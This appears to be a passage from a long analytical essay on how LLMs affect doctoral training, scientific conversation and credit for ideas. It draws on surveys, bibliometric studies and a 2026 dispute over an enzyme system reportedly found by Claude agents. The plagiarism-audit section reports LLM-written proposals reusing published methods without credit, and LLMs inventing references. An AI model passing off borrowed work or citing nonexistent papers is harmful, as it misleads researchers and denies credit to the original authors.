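Researchers could also track the total share of graduates who enter academia. In the invented programme, exactly half do so however many use AI, because students' plans affect only who uses it. If AI weakens students' training enough to keep them out of academic jobs, that share should fall as AI use rises. Comparing laboratories that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late would help to separate the effect of AI from that of a bad job market. Researchers could also compare universities that introduce rules on AI at different times, provided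 students follow the rules.

Neither comparison would measure expertise. To do that, researchers would have to give graduates tests without AI, like those in the doctorate-length trial described above, and test them again some years later. Saved drafts would show whether a student used an LLM to translate an argument or to produce it. Without such data, the study is good evidence that many students delegate some of their writing, but weak evidence about how this affects them as scientists.

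### Polished drafts

Supervisors see things that a LinkedIn profile doesn't show, though the ones who publish their experiences probably have stronger feelings about AI than most.

Rohn (2026, *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training*) recalls that the first paper she drafted as a doctoral student came back covered in red ink, with explanations of what was wrong. By her fourth paper, her supervisor hardly changed the first draft. Rohn later edited her own trainees' writing in the same way, but since about 2025 they have increasingly sent her manuscripts that AI has already polished. She finds the confident prose lulls her, and she has to work about twice as hard to spot sloppy logic or missing pieces. The trainees also miss out on the exchange through which she learned to argue.

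Rohn also retells an essay in *Science* by Bastien Le Guellec, a young clinician scientist whose supervisor used to criticize his drafts harshly. The more he relied on ChatGPT, the more the supervisor praised them. But he began to worry that the AI was letting him tell the story he wanted to believe, whereas writing it himself had exposed its weak points. He went back to writing without it. If he was right, his supervisor was giving more praise to ideas that had received less scrutiny, and neither of them could have seen this from the drafts alone.

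In a *Nature* careers column republished by Dementia Researcher, an associate dean at Chang'an University in China describes an apparently flawless doctoral proposal about how roots grow in different kinds of rock. When the dean asked how one detail of the experiment would work, the applicant fell silent. The applicant had given an AI model some field observations, objectives and hypotheses, and had not reviewed the literature. The proposal also left out differences between soils and landscapes that matter a great deal in the field. The question took a minute, which suggests that supervisors can still find out what a student understands by asking in person.

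Lizzie objects to AI-written drafts for a different reason. She has limited time to train people, and correcting a chatbot's sentences teaches the student nothing. She now joins a student's committee only if the student agrees to write without generative AI or to use it within narrow limits. Students who want to use it for grammar must show her examples of where grammar correction ends and plagiarism begins, and keep a record of the changes. She is less strict about code because people can test it in ways they can't test prose. That exemption wouldn't have helped Marta, whose script ran without errors but left out six of her gardens.

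### Projects that used to train someone

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev keeps a list of projects for rotations, the short trial periods that many American doctoral students spend in laboratories before choosing one to join. In *Thoughts on AI in academia*, he describes giving nine of these projects to each of two AI agents. The agents took about 15 minutes per project, and the total cost was about $60. Gusev writes that every result would have impressed him if a student had produced it after one or two months of full-time work. Most of the 18 solutions were neither creative nor elegant, but two used effective approaches that he hadn't thought of.

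He then didn't know what to do with them, because they were too complete to teach with but not complete enough to solve the underlying problems. A rotation exists so that a student can understand a problem well enough to spend years on it, and the code is almost a by-product. Gusev adds that nobody knows how much of the dull work in research also trains people to have ideas and check them.

This was one expert's judgement of projects he had chosen himself, and no student did the same projects for comparison. It still shows how incentives have changed, because a laboratory that needed those nine results once had to train somebody to get them, or wait. Weinberg expects deans to ask, similarly, why they pay students to spend years writing dissertations when AI could write them in months or less.

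*Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), an essay from the research institute Data & Society, reports that some scientists already use AI as a "proxy" graduate student. They try out half-formed ideas on it, ask it to attempt proofs and get an answer in minutes, where a student might need a week. The essay argues that students used to learn how to formulate a problem from such ideas. If their labour is no longer necessary, a professor has to choose to involve them and accept that the work will go more slowly.

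The essay draws on conversations, so it can't show how common this is. Professors could also use the time they save to teach. But the worry applies even to students who never use an LLM, because they may lose their training when someone else delegates work to one.

### Students with little help

All these accounts compare AI with a supervisor who reads drafts closely or hands out interesting problems, but many students don't have one. In a survey by the publisher Nature Portfolio (2025), 273 of 568 doctoral students in the United States, or 48%, spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor. Of these students, 72% were satisfied with their doctorate overall, compared with 81% of those who got an hour or more. For a student who gets stuck on Monday and won't see her supervisor until Friday, the alternative to a chatbot may be four days without help.

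Students do use LLMs this way. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 83 people writing graduate theses, of whom 79 used AI. Of those users, 73% consulted it when they were stuck and 89% used it to understand and organise earlier research. About 73% described it as an editor that helped them organise their thinking, and 34% as a tool that wrote for them. The sample is small, and respondents may have preferred the more flattering description, since 78% also used AI to draft or rewrite text. But someone who has an LLM rewrite a clumsy paragraph and then argues with the result may benefit much as Rohn did from her red ink.

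Several readers of Lizzie's post described working like this. One puts nearly all important writing through DeepL, a translation and editing tool, and considers its suggestions sentence by sentence to find the wording that best fits the intended meaning. Another often develops ideas further while deciding which of an AI tool's revisions to reject, but fears that students who rely on AI too much will become worse at writing and thinking.

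The dean at Chang'an University has tried to build such habits into training. Students first read the literature and form a hypothesis without AI. They then ask a chatbot to refute it, check the objections against field data, and trace the chatbot's ideas back to the original papers. Instead of checking first drafts, the dean now reads the chat logs and discusses them with the student. According to Dementia Researcher, this produced several new findings in six months. There was no comparison group, but the supervisor can see from the logs where the student struggled and which mistakes the student caught, which a polished draft doesn't show.

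A chatbot can teach only so much to a student who has nobody else to ask. An engineer at the University of New South Wales, quoted by Li, says that AI can help a great deal where people already know a lot, but that rigorous training matters most where knowledge is incomplete or uncertain, which is where doctoral students are supposed to work. Data & Society says that AI may open up forms of support that only some students used to get, but that students must also judge its answers before they have learned the judgement their field requires.

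The benefit is more straightforward for students who write in a second language. Data & Society reports that non-native speakers in particular find AI helpful in a research culture that rewards fluent presentation. One reader, a native English speaker who works in another language at a university, told Lizzie they had learned from the experience how valuable such help is. The reader thought students would be right to lie about using AI for grammar and style if Lizzie's rule forbade it.

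Lizzie replies that a ban need not hurt these students if their supervisors do their job. Nobody in her laboratory is a native English speaker, and she is happy to edit their text. She says correcting grammar is quick compared with teaching someone to write well, and that students who send her AI-edited text lose the chance to learn either from her. Her own students have good reason to accept her help, but one of her colleagues told her it was a relief to edit students' writing less, and that colleague's students may have to turn to a chatbot.

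## Evidence on collaboration and informal exchange

When a student takes her questions to a chatbot, both she and the colleague she would otherwise have asked miss out on a conversation. If many researchers do the same, they may talk to each other much less. This is hard to check, because most conversations leave no record. Two very large studies of scientists rely on publications, which are a poor guide to who talks to whom, and much of the evidence about conversation comes from programmers.

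### What a question to a colleague does

Suppose Marta had asked the postdoc down the corridor whether to leave out the six gardens where the street lamp broke. The postdoc might have told her that these were her most valuable gardens, because she could compare the same flowers with and without light. A good LLM might have pointed that out too, but it wouldn't have mentioned her project at lunch to a visitor with similar data from another city, who might then have become a co-author.

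Marta wouldn't notice losing any of this, because she wouldn't have asked for it. Even if everyone in a department had good reasons to ask a chatbot, they could all end up not knowing what their colleagues are working on.

In *Who Do You Trust More*, the neuroscientists Hong and Drew (2026) point out that an AI assistant is always available, doesn't compete with anyone and has no ego to defend. Feedback from colleagues can come late, feel hostile or serve somebody's private interests. Hong and Drew think early-career researchers may sensibly prefer to test their ideas on AI, but they fear that science will lose the arguments and scepticism it depends on.

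Gross et al. (2026), in *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter from early-career geoscientists, add that colleagues have convictions we can't change by rewording a prompt. That friction makes us explain ourselves and sometimes give up an argument. A researcher can ask an LLM to criticize her draft, but she also decides when the criticism stops, which is harder with a postdoc. Neither piece includes data. Gross et al. also accept that AI can help people prepare for discussions with colleagues.

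### Broader teams, more separate roles

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, compared scientists' work before and after LLMs became widely available. They tracked the publications of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, from 2011 to 2025. To see how teams divided the work, they used 137,120 papers whose authors reported their contributions using a standard list of 14 roles, such as software, formal analysis and supervision.

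| Average | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in which a scientist published that year | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Scientists who published in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% |
| Collaborators from outside the scientist's main field | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| Papers with at least one cross-field collaborator | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Roles reported per author | 4.78 | 4.56 |
| Overlap between two co-authors' roles | 0.379 | 0.357 |

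These scientists still collaborate with other people rather than working alone with a chatbot. In 2025 their collaborators came from 5.2 fields on average, while the trend up to 2022 predicted 4.4.

The change in roles fits the worry a little better. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between two co-authors as the number of roles they share divided by the number that at least one of them reports. Suppose Marta reports investigation, formal analysis, software and drafting, and the postdoc reports investigation, formal analysis and supervision. They share two of five roles, so their overlap is 0.4. If an LLM lets Marta do the formal analysis without the postdoc, they share only one of the five, and the overlap drops to 0.2.

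The real drop was much smaller, about 6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that team members may rely on one another less. That is possible, but two people can divide their roles with little overlap and still talk every day. They also report the same pattern when comparing papers with high and low rates of AI writing. If overlap fell even where authors hardly used LLMs to write, something else probably caused at least part of the decline.

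Zheng and colleagues then compared scientists whose recent papers contained a lot of AI-style text with similar scientists whose papers contained very little. The two groups had similar numbers of collaborators before 2023, and the heavy users had moderately more afterwards. The heavy users already worked across more fields before ChatGPT, including in 2015, so LLMs can't explain the whole gap. The gap later widened, and LLMs may have encouraged people who already liked to explore.

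Scientists with collaborators from many fields tend to publish in many fields themselves. The result most relevant to conversation is that this link was weaker among the heavy users and weakened further after 2022, as one would expect if an LLM can teach a biologist enough engineering to work without an engineer. But the link was already weaker in this group before LLMs became common, so LLMs could explain only the later change. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that LLMs caused it, and mention remote work after the pandemic and changes in funding as other possible influences.

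Like the studies of individual output, this one leaves out newcomers such as Marta, because it included only researchers with at least three publications before 2022. Someone with an established network loses little by using an LLM in place of a few conversations with colleagues, but a newcomer still has to build a network.

### Narrower topics and lonely crowds

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026 with data up to 2025. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, going back to 1980. They studied AI tools in general, which for most of that period were older methods such as image classifiers. Using a model to search titles and abstracts for signs that AI had been used as a research method, they found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75%.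 A paper would not normally be counted just because a scientist had ChatGPT write the whole discussion section.

To measure the range of topics, the team used a language model to represent each paper as a point in space, with similar papers close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The AI papers' range was 4.63% smaller.

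Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. Their comparison shows only that AI papers are more alike than other papers, which is partly to be expected when papers share a method. If scientists had written all the AI papers in addition to their usual work, science as a whole would not have narrowed. It would narrow if AI drew people away from other topics, which it plausibly might. James Evans, a co-author of the study, explains in Brown's (2026) *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that AI is good at finding faint patterns in large datasets, so its users gather in fields that already have such data.

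Career incentives may also encourage scientists to use AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. These figures need the same caution as the early estimates of LLM productivity, because prolific authors have more chances to count as AI users. The gap remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but this comparison doesn't fully remove the problem.

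The finding closest to scientific conversation is about papers that build on the same work. Suppose five later papers cite one original paper. They form ten pairs, so there can be at most ten citations among them. If there are three, Hao and colleagues put the "follow-on engagement" at 30%. In general, for *n* later papers with *k* citations among them,

engagement = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Engagement was 22% lower when the original was an AI paper, so a rate of 30% would become 23.4%. The team calls this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers focus on the same popular paper but pay little attention to one another.

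Another explanation, which implies less isolation among researchers, is that people use AI papers as tools. A plant biologist and a cancer researcher may both cite a program that predicts protein structures without having any reason to cite each other. The team's data give this some support, since the papers that cited an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a conventional one.

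The team also found pairs of very similar papers in which neither cited the other, which may mean that their authors unknowingly duplicated work. The most similar pair without a citation was much closer than the most similar pair with one, but there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so one would expect the closest match to be among them.

AI papers also had smaller teams, with 31% fewer junior scientists and 11% fewer established ones. This is more worrying for training than the citation patterns, because junior scientists can't learn from a team they aren't on. The teams may be smaller only because computer work needs fewer people than laboratory work. Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT.

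Zheng and colleagues found almost the opposite about topics. After 2022, papers in major fields were spread more evenly over topics, and scientists who left their own field moved into a wider range of other fields. Both studies can be right because they define AI use differently. A scientist needs a large dataset to train an image classifier, but not to ask an LLM what an unfamiliar term means. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about the effects of LLMs.

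### Programmers and their colleagues

Software developers aren't scientists, but they took up LLMs early, and they ask each other the kind of question Marta might ask about her script. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They often said that they now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent 80% to 90% of questions to Claude.

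The same employee was also asking far more questions than before. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week, and now asks fifty and sends 80% to Claude, still asks colleagues ten. The share of questions sent to an LLM is therefore not enough by itself to show that people talk less.

About half of the employees said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed, but others noticed a loss. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but believed they now got better answers and learned faster. Another disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" in reply to a question, which suggests that the person being asked can also start the shift from asking colleagues to asking Claude.

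These employees build the product they were describing, and their answers weren't anonymous, so they may have played down its disadvantages. Anthropic warns that the results probably don't apply to other organisations. The models the employees used are also well out of date, and a newer one can answer more of the questions they still took to colleagues in 2025.

*How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes a study in which researchers followed 30 developers on software teams for 5 to 12 days, collected 834 short reports during and after work, and then surveyed 131 other developers. In the survey, 51% said they now asked AI for technical help they would once have sought from a person, and 62% found it easier to ask without fear of embarrassment. Developers still went to colleagues for context, such as what a customer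 needed or how the team had handled something before.

Only 28% of the developers said that interruptions had decreased, and 32% disagreed, even though half seem to have moved technical questions to AI. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), another study of developers, likewise found little or no reduction in meetings and email. People may have kept their scheduled conversations and lost some of the quick questions, which would reconcile these findings. That would be bad for informal exchange in science, because people don't schedule meetings to ask small questions.

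Small interview studies suggest that AI tools can both weaken and support collaboration among software developers. In *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026), based on interviews with 13 professionals at four companies, developers increasingly consulted AI instead of colleagues, which weakened mentoring. Some teams had also begun to reason through problems together with an AI tool. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a developer at a small Italian firm described having better discussions with colleagues after exploring an unfamiliar topic with an AI tool.

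### An almost empty forum

The clearest sign that people will ask an LLM instead of another person comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Users posted about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). They posted 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026.

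LLMs didn't start Stack Overflow's decline. The yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many users disliked the site's harsh moderation. But the total then fell by 92% in three years. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to both, which is hard to explain by moderation or a general loss of interest in forums.

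Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

These percentages are shares of a rapidly shrinking total, so they don't show that people still bring hard problems to other people as often as they did. If the same percentages held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to about 59,000 in 2025, a drop of roughly 70%. Easier questions fell by a larger percentage.

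Asking strangers on a forum differs from asking colleagues at work. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, which people use more for company, did not see a comparable decline. People may stop asking strangers for facts long before they stop talking to friends. The trouble is that friendships in a laboratory often begin with a factual question, particularly for newcomers.

### Help for people outside the network

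Kusumegi and colleagues hypothesize, more hopefully, that LLMs could give outsiders the advice that circulates in invisible colleges (informal networks of researchers), but they don't test this. If they are right, the system could become fairer even as insiders talk to each other less.

The hypothesis is most plausible for knowledge that someone has written down but an outsider wouldn't know to look for, such as how to answer a hostile reviewer. It is less plausible for knowledge that nobody has written down. The builders of the TEA laser wrongly believed that their electrodes needed precise machining, and an LLM trained on their papers would presumably have repeated the mistake. A language model also can't usually tell a student which group is about to publish the same result, and it won't recommend her for a job.

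Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by measuring how far each paper's references had moved from the fields its author usually cited. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average rose from 0.270 to 0.315 for scientists in poorer non-English-speaking countries, but stayed fairly flat in English-speaking ones. This fits the idea that LLMs help outsiders explore unfamiliar fields. However, Chinese scientists probably account for most of the rise, and many of them are hardly outsiders any more. Junior scientists, who should also gain if LLMs replace connections, showed little change, while established scientists moved further from their usual fields. Zheng and colleagues suggest that junior scientists are under more pressure to specialise.

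Access to knowledge also doesn't guarantee recognition from a community. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, studied Stack Overflow users over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers, and their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, but askers accepted a smaller share of them than before. Regular answerers posted less and had more of their answers accepted.

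Outsiders may also have the most to lose in the long run. Stack Overflow turned private know-how into public text that anyone could search and that LLMs could learn from. Kim and colleagues point out that when a programmer solves a new problem with a chatbot instead, no community checks the answer and no searchable record remains. Outsiders then have nobody to ask about problems too new for the models to have learned about, while insiders can still ask one another.

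### Counting conversations

Co-authorship is a poor measure of how much people talk. Marta's paper has the same authors whether she visits the postdoc twenty times or never, and the visits would appear in the acknowledgements at most. Large teams also include co-authors who have never spoken. Danús and colleagues found that in political science, a study of co-authors would miss most of the ties between researchers. LLMs could even make it easier to start a project with a distant stranger, in which case co-authorship would increase while informal conversation declined.

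Citations are no better as a record of informal exchange, because researchers cite people they have never met and may leave out a colleague whose remark in conversation changed the project. Both records also lag, since a paper from 2023 may reflect conversations from 2020.

A better method would be to ask scientists about their conversations soon after they happen, as the study of 30 developers did. A phone could prompt them a few times a day to report the last time they got stuck, whom or what they asked, and whether they learned anything they hadn't asked about. The last item matters because it covers the benefits that a chatbot is least likely to replace. The study should count all questions, including those to LLMs, so that a rise in questions to Claude isn't mistaken for a drop in questions to colleagues.

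A yearly survey could also show whether scientists still hear about each other's unpublished work. Everyone in a department would list the unpublished projects their colleagues were working on, and the organisers would check the answers. If people who rely heavily on LLMs come to know less about their colleagues' work than they used to, they have probably lost some informal exchange, even if they attend as many meetings as before.

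Researchers can't go back and collect phone reports from 2021, so studies using these methods would need to compare laboratories that use LLMs a lot with similar ones that use them little. Acknowledgements, however, go back decades, so researchers could repeat the work of Danús and colleagues on papers from before and after 2022 to see whether authors now thank fewer people. A fall would be hard to interpret on its own, but together with the phone reports it would be fairly convincing.

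## Audits and disputes over credit for ideas and sources

An author can thank a colleague for an idea if she remembers who suggested it, but if an LLM suggested it, she may not know that it came from someone else's work. The people whose work the LLM drew on then lose credit, although nobody intended this.

This could happen to Marta's paper on moths in several ways. The LLM might restate another ecologist's explanation without naming a source. It might supply a reference that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim. It might also pass on another user's idea. If the postdoc down the corridor described an unpublished result to a chatbot last year, and the company used that conversation to train its next model, Marta could get the postdoc's idea from the LLM and be unable to find out whose it was by searching the literature.

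### Borrowed methods

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for unacknowledged borrowing in 50 research documents written by LLMs. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 36 of these, all proposals for new projects. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that carries out whole machine-learning projects. The other four were sample proposals from an earlier study by Si and co-authors, in which experts rated LLM-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

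Gupta and Pruthi instead told their 13 experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to find the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers to ask whether they agreed.

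The source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Another six accusations went unconfirmed because the source authors couldn't be reached, and counting those gives 36%. Emailing the source authors was very useful because, judging from the published counts, they rejected six of the 18 accusations they checked. If they would also have upheld two thirds of the unconfirmed accusations, the total would be about 32%.

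One example of this borrowing is a sample proposal from the earlier study that used a "resonance graph" to measure how uncertain an LLM is about its answers. The method matched one in a 2023 paper part by part, except that the paper called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. The paper's authors agreed that the proposal had copied their method. The experts in the earlier study missed the copying, probably because they were judging how novel and feasible the proposals were and had no reason to look for a source.

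Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the LLM may have learned to disguise existing work, but that assumption seems unnecessary. LLMs routinely reword things, and a request for something new encourages new terms. The software that produced the proposals began by retrieving papers on the topic, so in some cases the source may have been among the search results. If so, a log of those results would be the first place to look for it.

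The study has some weaknesses. People told to find plagiarism tend to find it, although the emails correct for much of this bias. The experts also chose which three of five proposals to judge, and may have picked ones that seemed familiar. The models used are more than two years old.

The biggest weakness is that nobody examined 50 human proposals in the same way. Doctoral students reinvent existing methods too, and an expert told to presume plagiarism would judge some of their proposals plagiarized. The 24% figure therefore shows that borrowing by LLMs is common, but not that LLMs borrow more than people do.

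### Why software misses it

To test whether plagiarism software would catch these cases, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers by rewriting them, and measured how many of the disguised versions LLMs could recognise as plagiarism.

| What the LLM had to work with | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the paper it copied | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 68.5% | 51.3% |
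| The proposal and its own memory | 32.7% | 1.3% |

The models were good at comparing two texts but much worse at finding the right text to compare. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. Each copied a single paper on purpose, so borrowing that mixes several sources should be even harder to catch. The test contained no original proposals, so it didn't measure how often the software would wrongly flag original work.

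Like the software, Marta could easily recognise her full-moon explanation if she had the article it came from, but she has to find the article first. A specialist who has read everything on moths and moonlight would have a better chance of finding it, which is another reason for her to visit the postdoc.

### References that lead nowhere

False references are easier to define than borrowed ideas. According to Gupta and Pruthi, Asai and co-authors found in 2024 that LLMs without a search tool invented 78% to 90% of the papers they cited. That figure is now mainly historical, because many research tools look up real papers before writing.

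A language model with a search tool is more likely to cite papers that exist, but its references can still be wrong. The cited paper may not support the claim, or may support it only by repeating an earlier paper, whose authors should have had the credit. Software can check in seconds whether a paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim, and has to know the field to notice that the original source is missing.

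Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, worry most that whoever had an idea first will go uncited. Authors who cite carelessly tend to name famous people instead, and Radu and Rocher argue that this does most harm to groups who are already cited too little. They note, for example, that women's research gets fewer citations than comparable research by men.

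Evidence is mixed on whether LLMs make this worse. When Gupta and Pruthi asked LLMs to add citations to their proposals, the models mostly named a few well-known papers. But researchers whom Kusumegi and colleagues identified as LLM adopters cited slightly less famous work than other researchers did. Both findings can be true because a model relying on its training data will favour widely discussed papers, while a search tool can find obscure ones.

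The rate of false references also depends heavily on whether one counts references or papers. If 1% of references were false and the errors fell at random, roughly 40% of papers with 50 references would contain at least one (1 − 0.99^50). Real errors probably cluster in the work of careless authors, which would lower the share of papers affected.

People also cite papers they haven't read and copy mistakes from each other's reference lists. To show how many citation errors LLMs add, an audit would have to apply the same checks to papers from before ChatGPT. It doesn't need this comparison for references to completely invented papers, because a person rarely makes up a title, a journal and plausible authors by accident.

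### The enzyme that two teams found

The third way to lose credit, through one's own conversations with a model, was mostly hypothetical until autumn 2026. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search began with a prompt to find new and interesting examples in a huge collection of DNA sequences. Over 21 hours, about 950 Claude agents gathered roughly 200,000 of the enzymes, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

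One agent found a long row of evenly spaced repeats in viral DNA, beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The virus infects bacteria. According to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and reported the find to human reviewers as a new system. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA during an infection. Nobody knows what ART does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

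Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, thought it looked familiar. He had come across these enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that carry them. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on a *New York Times* report.

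The team had, however, shared its work with Claude. Its members regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He told the Anadolu news agency that Claude could also access parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, and he told Anadolu that the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins.

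In the Anadolu interview, Mestre says that he can't tell whether Claude's result drew on his work, and he does not claim that Anthropic took it deliberately. Sabah nevertheless used the word "stolen" in the headline when it carried the interview, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026). Mestre says he worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on a good deal of existing knowledge and human guidance than that it was an "autonomous discovery".

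Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If all of this is true, the idea couldn't have reached Anthropic's laboratory from Copenhagen through training or through an employee who read the transcripts. But the statement about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, who never said that he had published. The agent's literature search couldn't have protected his team either, because it could find only published work.

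The idea may also have been less secret than either side's account implies. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." Anthropic says that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a somewhat similar system. Hints could have reached the model through public text rather than anyone's private conversations.

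### How much Claude did

People would disagree about how much credit Claude deserved even if it had never seen the Copenhagen work. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes two phases. Claude searched without human intervention in the first, but in the second the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Amodei said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

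Mestre adds that the agents worked on a narrow problem, with data that experts had already processed. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it independently. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". One argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. This is a little harsh, since CRISPR research began when somebody noticed a strange row of repeats. But if the biologist is right, most of the credit for ART should still go to whoever works out what it does.

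### What would settle the dispute

It is easy to confuse whether the Copenhagen team found the system first with whether Claude got it from them. Even if the team found it a year earlier, Claude could still have found it independently.

Dated drafts and analyses would answer the first question. The best evidence may be the team's conversations with Claude, because Anthropic's servers should have recorded when they took place, and Anthropic could hardly argue that Mestre made them up later. Until he publishes this material or shows it to a neutral expert, outsiders can't compare the two findings.

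The second question is harder to answer. An independent auditor could search the model's training data for the team's nickname, its gene labels or sentences from its drafts. A match would show that the information had reached the model. If the search found nothing, that would be strong but not conclusive evidence that it hadn't, because a search for exact words would miss a paraphrase.

Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how the agent noticed the repeats, but weaker evidence about why this enzyme made the final 20 out of 3,500. A human scientist who had heard a rumour about the enzyme would also have looked at the DNA and seen the repeats.

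The most informative test would be to run the search again, many times, with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first mentioned the system to Claude. What matters is the ratio

P(search finds ART, if the idea leaked) / P(search finds ART, if it didn't)

Suppose a leak would make the search succeed 90% of the time. If the older model finds ART in 80% of its runs, the ratio of the two rates is about 1.1, and the match between the two findings is almost no evidence of a leak. If the older model finds it in only 1% of runs, the ratio is 90, and the match is very suspicious. The older model might also fail because it is worse at biology. Testers could check for this by planting artificial repeats beside other enzymes and seeing whether the model detects them.

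Coincidence is quite plausible on the public evidence. Both teams were looking for oddities in the same family of enzymes, and biologists have learned since CRISPR to look for long rows of repeats. Nothing made public shows that a leak occurred. But Anthropic holds most of the records that could rule one out, and it also benefits from the claim of discovery.

### Keeping ideas away from chatbots

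The dispute is unresolved, but Mestre says he has stopped using Claude. He proposes that companies that want scientists to trust them with unpublished work set clear rules on how long they keep data, ask for explicit consent instead of relying on vague default settings, strictly separate what users type from what models train on, and provide a way to audit which connected services an agent can reach.

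Some researchers had already decided not to take the risk. In Guangming Daily's *What Academic Norms Do We Need in the AI Era?* (2026), the chemist Deng Shenzhen describes stopping a student from uploading nearly a year of experimental data to an AI platform for analysis. Deng's group now forbids putting unpublished data, process settings or research ideas into public AI tools.

The rule protects credit, but it also makes a chatbot much less useful to someone like Marta, who can hardly get help with her analysis without describing her gardens. Colleagues can steal ideas too, but a researcher who tells the postdoc about her idea knows whom to suspect if it is stolen, and can ask that person directly.

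### Who owns an idea that an LLM suggested

If Marta spends three years on a research question she picked from an LLM's list, credit for the idea might belong to her, to the researchers whose papers were behind the suggestion, to the company that made the LLM, or to nobody.

Cao Shuiyan, a physicist at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, makes the case for Marta in the same Guangming Daily article. Cao asks LLMs for ideas and finds some inspiring, but many fail on closer inspection because they ignore a necessary condition, predict a signal too weak to measure, or resemble recent papers. Cao therefore argues that originality belongs to whoever made the key scientific judgements and did the substantial creative work, and that it matters much less who suggested the idea first. Scientists usually treat a colleague's casual suggestion over lunch the same way.

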